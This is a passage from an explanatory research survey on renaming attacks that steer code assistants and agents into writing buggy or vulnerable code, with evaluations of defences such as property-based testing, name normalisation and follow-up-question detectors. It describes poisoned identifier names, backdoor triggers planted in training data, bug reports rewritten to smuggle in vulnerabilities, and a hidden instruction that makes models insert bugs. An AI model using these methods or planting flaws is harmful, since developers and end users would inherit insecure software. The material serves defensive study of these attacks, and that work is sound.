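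A wrong boundary condition usually doesn't match any of the bad patterns a tool checks for. In the delivery example, `total > 50` and `total >= 50` are both valid Python, and each is correct in some programs. A tool can't determine which is correct here without the shop's policy. The faulty `derivative` function returns a list, as it should, so a type checker wouldn't flag it either. A rule that warned about every comparison that might be off by one would flag a large part of any project, and programmers would soon switch it off.

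Analysers are more likely to catch a wrong boundary when it makes the program do something that is never acceptable, such as reading past the end of a list or dividing by zero, but they can still miss it. *BugScope* (2025) explains that traditional tools mostly ignore the meaning of names and treat a program as a graph. If the program calls a library function whose code the tool doesn't have, somebody has to describe its behaviour by hand before the tool can find the error.

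A missing check is also hard to find, because there is no suspicious line for a tool to match. The tool needs a rule for when a check is necessary. Such rules exist for well-known dangers. A rule against building database commands out of a visitor's text would probably flag the unsafe query from GitHub Copilot, the worst result in the XOXO study. The faulty redirect function is harder to catch. Its check was there and lacked only a dot, so a tool that looks for the presence of a check would not flag it.

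Tools miss even some well-known dangers. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) cites work in which two popular security analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, often passed code that human analysts had confirmed as insecure. It also cites a study that found 27 recurring kinds of false alarm in three commercial tools. Some newer systems use a language model to write the rules, for example from past bug fixes. According to *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), these systems still rely on patterns, which often can't describe flaws that depend on what the code is meant to do.

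Flaws of that kind are common in generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists functional bugs as one of the two types that studies report most often. Some automatic quality measures may give a program a better score when it lacks a check, because it is shorter and has fewer branches. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) warns against treating short or simple code as good code, since the model may have left out something the task requires.

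## What reduces the risk, and do coding agents that run tests escape it?

Testing the finished code on unusual inputs is the most dependable protection because it works whatever caused the fault. Replacing every name before the model reads the code could block renaming attacks, but it would lower quality somewhat. Retraining on attacked examples did little when researchers tried it on small classifiers. Coding agents can run tests and correct their own mistakes, yet six agents still wrote vulnerable code in 23 to 56% of attempts when the surrounding code had misleading names.

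### Tests that go beyond a few examples

Property-based testing checks a general rule on many random inputs, so nobody has to work out each answer by hand. For the `derivative` function, one such rule is that integrating the result and putting back the constant should restore the original polynomial:

```python
def restores_polynomial(xs):
    d = derivative(xs)
    rebuilt = [xs[0]] + [c / (i + 1) for i, c in enumerate(d)]
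    return rebuilt == xs
```

The faulty function breaks this rule for every single-element list. Given `[7]`, it returns `[0]`, and the rebuilt list is `[7, 0.0]`. If a tool generates 100 lists and picks each length uniformly at random from one to ten, the chance that none has exactly one element is about one in 38,000.

The choice of rule matters more than the number of inputs. If a tester instead checked that the derivative's value matches the slope of the polynomial at random points, the faulty function would pass, because `[0]` and `[]` both stand for zero. A rule that the delivery fee never rises as the order grows would also miss the fault in the shop function from the previous section, which wrongly charges for an order of exactly 50. For the unsafe redirect function, a good rule is that putting random letters directly in front of `example.com` must never produce an accepted address.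 This would expose the missing dot at once, but the tester would need to have thought of the attack already to come up with the rule.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. EvalPlus does this with its reference solutions. Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference, so the second program might be an older version of the function or another model's attempt. If the first program returns `[0]` for `[7]` and the second returns `[]`, the disagreement draws attention to the faulty check, though somebody still has to decide which answer is right. The test misses the bug if both programs return `[0]`.

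Differential testing of the attacker's commit would find nothing either, because renaming doesn't change the code's behaviour. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied 14 kinds of edit throughout three Python projects and used differential testing to confirm that the edits preserved behaviour. All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same result before and after.

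Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and reports any change that doesn't make a test fail. Suppose a project has only the four `derivative` tests with longer lists. Changing `len(xs) <= 1` to `len(xs) < 1` doesn't affect their results, so the tool reports the change, which shows that no test uses a list with one element. This change also happens to correct the result for such lists. The same is true of the shop function, where changing `>` to `>=` has no effect on the tests unless one uses a total of exactly 50. Mutation testing is therefore good at finding untested boundaries, but a programmer who then copies the expected answer from the program's output will write the bug into the test.

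| Method | When it exposes the `derivative` bug | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | The rule fixes the length of the result | Somebody states the right rule |
| Differential testing | The other program returns `[]` | The two programs don't share the fault |
| Mutation testing | A programmer adds the missing test | The programmer knows the right answer |

Štorek and colleagues did not try any of these methods against their attack. Mutation testing also has a known limit. The HumanEval+ tests that detected artificial bugs caught fewer of GPT-4's wrong programs than the tests that caught other models' real mistakes.

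### Asking again with different names

If a poisoned name caused the fault, the same request with other names should usually produce a correct program. A tool could make four copies of the prompt, replace all the project's names in each, and have the model write a program from each copy and from the original. It would then run the five programs on the same inputs and flag any input for which their outputs differ.

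Suppose each set of random names has a 1% chance of causing a wrong program (an invented figure). All four copies would then give correct programs about 96% of the time, and the program from the poisoned prompt would stand out. The tool has to replace every name in every copy, because a copy that keeps the poisoned name may cause the same fault.

This method can't detect errors that don't depend on the names. If the model misunderstands 4% of tasks whatever the names, all five programs for those tasks will be wrong in the same way and agree. The method also misses faults that the shared inputs never trigger. The redirect function behaves correctly on ordinary web addresses, so the programs would appear to agree unless the tool tried a hostile one. False alarms are likely where the request is vague, since one program may return `[0]` for a constant and another `[]`, both for good reasons.

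The tool also has to compare what the programs do, because correct programs can easily differ in their text. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) tried to predict whether a model had solved a programming-contest problem from how well ten of its answers agreed, apparently without running them. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Agreement scored 0.50 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

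Running the programs would avoid that problem, but the method would still need five times as many model calls and a supply of good inputs. That would hardly be practical for an assistant that completes code while the programmer types, but it would be more practical for writing a function that handles payments or passwords.

### Replacing names before the model reads them

An assistant could also convert the context to a standard form before it reaches the model. The two versions of the `total` function from the first section, one with `amount` and one with `ledger`, would both become:

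```python
def f1(a1, a2):
    v1 = a1 + a2
    return v1
```

The model then receives the same text whichever name the attacker chose, so renaming a variable has no effect. No other defence here blocks this completely. However, names inside docstrings, comments and strings need the same treatment, and the names of outside libraries have to stay. The attacker can also still reorder functions or rewrite loops.

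Removing descriptive names also takes information away from the model. Štorek and colleagues argue that this can significantly degrade its output, but they did not measure how much. The experiments by Le and colleagues support the concern, since GPT-4o could no longer recognise a Minesweeper program once its names were removed.

Replacing names with other sensible ones might hurt performance less. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a translator that sits between a coding agent and a project. It splits names into words and replaces each word the same way throughout the project. If `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, for example, every other `Query` becomes `Ledger`. When the agent edits a file or runs a command, the translator restores the original names. On software issues more recent than the models, agents solved about as many tasks as before, even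 when three other kinds of rewriting were applied too, though they had to do more work.

The researchers built this translator to test agents' memory, but a similar tool could serve as a defence. If it picked new names at random, an attacker could not predict what the model would read, so searching for a harmful name would not help. The new names could still cause an error by chance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the estimated risk from one random renaming was about 0.6%, but replacing every name is a much bigger change.

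A third option is to have a language model rewrite the code in a standard style. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, tested this against backdoors. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. Ten language models each rewrote 100 poisoned examples per type of attack. The table shows how often the rewriting removed the trigger, from the least to the most successful model:

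| Trigger | Removed |
|---|---|
| Names chosen by an adversarial search | 92–100% |
| An extra piece added to a name | 78–99% |
| Code that never runs | 93–100% |
| An unusual style, such as `while` where most people use `for` | 48–77% |

Rewriting the code removed most name triggers but gave only partial protection against style triggers. This is encouraging for a defence against renaming attacks, but they work differently from backdoors. A backdoor works only when its trigger is present, so removing the trigger is enough to stop it. A renaming attack exploits a model's general sensitivity to its prompt, so the rewritten code could itself lead the model to a wrong answer when the decision is close. The rewriting model may also keep a misleading name, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when researchers asked it to make obfuscated code readable.

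Enforcing a single style by fixed rules takes fewer resources, but it only helps if the rules cover the construct the attacker used. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor in the classifier CodeBERT worked on 89.1% of inputs that contained its trigger. A rule that imposed a different variant of the same construct cut this success rate to 7.2%, while a rule about an unrelated construct left it at 89.0%. When the rule imposed the attacker's variant, the success rate rose to 99.2%.

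### Recording where code came from

Assistants could log which files and contributors supplied each piece of context, so that investigators could trace a faulty function back to the renaming that caused it. A log wouldn't prevent the fault, and investigators would consult it only after someone had found the bug. Štorek and colleagues also expect high storage costs and note that an investigator can't repeat the request once the provider has retired the model.

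They would like assistants to process code from different sources separately, so that a stranger's code has less influence. But they say current methods can't separate and measure each source's influence inside a language model.

Developers could approve the context before every request, but Štorek and colleagues reject this as an unreasonable burden. Reviewers would also miss many attacks. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to identify poisoned examples, and took each group's majority vote. The groups found 50 to 75% of the examples with name triggers, and between a third and just over half of the examples they flagged were clean. The participants knew that some of the code was poisoned, which a developer working on a feature normally wouldn't know.

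An automatic filter can check the model's output instead. GitHub Copilot has had one for security flaws since February 2023, but the unsafe database query in the XOXO demonstration got past it. These filters have to work within a fraction of a second, so they rely on small models or simple patterns.

### Follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues developed a method called QueRE, which asks a model about 50 questions after it has answered, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" For a request $x$, an answer $a$ and a question $q_j$, it records the probability that the model replies "yes":

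$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

A simple classifier learns how much weight to give each of these numbers. The replies can be false, as long as they differ between the cases the classifier must tell apart.

In one test, a hidden instruction told GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini to put bugs into its solutions to contest problems. The detection method QueRE distinguished these models from unaltered ones with 99.1% accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100% for GPT-4o mini. A classifier that used only the model's token probabilities reached 94.6% and 88.5%, respectively, so such an instruction is fairly easy to detect.

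A renaming attack doesn't instruct the model to write bugs, so the model's replies may look normal. Sam and colleagues did not test this case, so their results on ordinary mistakes are probably a better guide. When QueRE predicted whether a contest solution was correct, it scored 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, where guessing scores 0.5. That might be good enough to decide which programs a person should review first, but it would let many faulty ones through. GPT-4o judged which solutions were correct, so some of the labels may be wrong.

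The questions can run in parallel, which limits the delay. If a provider hides the token probabilities, the method can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. Using estimates made little difference to the method's score in a test on factual questions, but it multiplies the number of calls.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a model further on examples that fooled it, together with the right answers. Štorek and colleagues tried this on three small classifiers that judge whether a C function contains a defect. They attacked every function in the training set and added one altered version of each. Where an attack had failed, they used the version that left the model least sure of the right answer. After training on the enlarged set, they attacked the models again:

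| Classifier | ASR before | ASR after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% | 99.35% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% | 99.93% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% | 87.42% | 177 | 444 |

Only CodeT5+ became harder to attack, and the search still succeeded on most of its functions. The other two models seemed to become easier to attack, but the attack's earlier success rates against them had varied by about six percentage points between runs, so the increase may be chance. Training on one altered version of each function is probably too little to defend against a search that can try hundreds of names.

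These models classify functions rather than write code, and each was right only about 62% of the time before any attack. A model that is barely better than guessing is easy to push to the other answer. The experiment gives reason to doubt that adversarial fine-tuning would protect a code-writing model, but the researchers did not try it on one. A large model trained on many renamed versions of each prompt might do better.

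### Misleading names and coding agents

A coding agent reads more of a project than an assistant that completes one function, so it has more chances to encounter a poisoned name, but it can also run and correct its code. *NameTrap* tested six agents on Python files from 31 popular GitHub projects. The researchers removed the lines that two security scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, had flagged for one of four types of vulnerability, and the agents had to fill the gaps. Before they did, an attacking agent renamed variables, functions and parameters to suit the chosen vulnerability. It tested the file with a trial completion after each round of renaming and stopped once a completion contained the vulnerability.

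The table shows how often the victim then wrote the chosen vulnerability, and how often it did so with random names and with neutral ones. All six agents ran on Qwen 3.5 27B, including Claude Code and Codex, which normally run models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Agent | Targeted names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 56.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| OpenCode | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
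| mini-swe-agent | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Code | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex | 24.7% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| OpenHands | 23.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

The original files had a rate of zero only because the researchers had discarded any file that produced the vulnerability in any of ten trial runs. A file with a 5% risk in each run would pass that screening about 60% of the time, so some of the successes with random and neutral names may be ordinary mistakes.

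The difference between 31.1% and 6.6% is better evidence that names matter than the XOXO benchmark results, which had no such controls. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the attacker kept only files that had already worked in a trial. If the random and neutral names did not go through the same trials, the comparison favours the targeted names.

The XOXO attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time on the same four types of vulnerability, but it was limited to 200 queries. Štorek and colleagues needed thousands per attack to produce working but vulnerable programs on CWEval. The low figure shows that random names are an inefficient way to get a particular flaw, but not how often XOXO would succeed with its usual number of queries.

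The researchers also ran three of the agents with ten models. The attack succeeded 22.3% of the time on average, ranging from 5.0% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4 mini to 75.0% for OpenCode with Gemma 4 31B. With Codex, the same Gemma model wrote the vulnerability only 11.8% of the time, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The ten included none of the strongest models of 2026, and success rates for those could be quite different.

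An attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. The researchers tested this with command injection, where a visitor's text ends up in a command that the computer runs. They prepared files with one model and gave them to agents running each of the others. With Claude Code, the flaw appeared at least once in 66 of 90 combinations of models. This makes the attack more practical than XOXO, whose search assumes the attacker has a close copy of the victim's setup.

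A one-sentence reminder to avoid vulnerabilities lowered the average rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 of the 30 combinations of agent and model, rose in 15 and stayed the same in 2. One explanation in *NameTrap* is that the names make the unsafe choice look like an established project convention, so an agent can follow them without noticing any conflict with the reminder.

### Scanning what the agent wrote

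Seven security tools found none of the targeted flaws in the poisoned files, because the files contained only odd names until an agent completed them. *NameTrap* counted an attack as successful when Bandit or Semgrep reported the targeted vulnerability in the completed code at medium severity or higher. Running the same two free tools on the agent's output would therefore have flagged every successful attack in the study.

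This is only partly reassuring, because a flaw that the scanners missed didn't count as a successful attack. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, checked for flaws independently. They rewrote bug reports for 150 real programming tasks so that each also asked for a harmful addition, described as routine maintenance, and gave them to mini-swe-agent with three models. In 51.7% of cases, the agent fixed the original bug, passed the project's tests and included the planted vulnerability. Semgrep flagged only 32 to 40% of these patches, depending on the model, and Bandit flagged 10 to 13%.

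Combining scanners with language models that read both the report and the patch worked best but still misclassified about a third of cases. These attacks used explicit requests, so they provide little evidence about renaming, but they show that an agent's patch can pass every functional test and still contain a serious vulnerability, which scanners may miss.

### When agents run tests

An agent that wrote the faulty `derivative` function and ran the two examples in its docstring would see both pass. If it ran all five HumanEval tests, it would see the last one fail and could correct the function. An agent that writes its own tests after reading its code may expect the faulty result, as models did in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

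A direct experiment would give an agent a project with a deliberately harmful renaming, let it write and run tests, and then count the hidden unit tests its code fails. None of the studies in this section did that. *NameTrap* chose its names deliberately but measured vulnerabilities rather than failed tests. Two other studies measured failed tests but changed the code at random instead of searching for harmful changes.

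In one study, Chen and colleagues tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent has to edit the project so that tests for the issue pass and nothing else breaks. They replaced names in the project, reordered its functions, rewrote the code near the bug and reworded the issue. The share of issues that agents solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the names did more harm than any other single change.

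The names had probably helped the models recall the projects. When Chen and colleagues showed each model parts of an issue without any of the project's code, it recalled details it had not been given for more than 65% of the issues, and the actual fix or the tests for at least 18%. On newer issues, which the models can't have seen in training, changing the names didn't lower the success rate. More than 80% of the extra actions the agents took on the transformed projects were for navigating the code. This suggests that agents handle ordinary renaming in unfamiliar code fairly well, but none of the new names were chosen to mislead them.

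Mahmud and colleagues tested two agents, each with four models, on 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Each altered project combined three kinds of edit picked at random from the 14, which include renaming local variables, swapping the branches of an `if`, and adding code that never runs. Agents don't behave identically each time, so the researchers ran them repeatedly on both the original and the altered projects.

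The share of solved issues fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes had a larger drop than weaker models. Most of the harm fell on a few issues, which an attacker could look for. Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used random edits, and someone who searched for damaging ones could only do more harm.

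Neither study shows how many of the failed attempts were partly wrong programs. Some renamings cause obvious failures. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), an experiment replaced up to 19 names in a library that an agent had to use. When many names were replaced, the agent's code often failed to import, so it stopped before doing anything. The agent had sometimes used the library's old names or invented new ones. An agent that runs its code will notice such a crash immediately, but a wrong result for one unusual input gives it no reason to recheck the code.

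Agents sometimes notice the tampering. When Mahmud and colleagues planted unused code in too many files, the agents often recognised that something was wrong and restored the original project, for instance with `git reset`, so the researchers had to limit these edits to ten files at a time. A single plausible new name would be much harder to spot.
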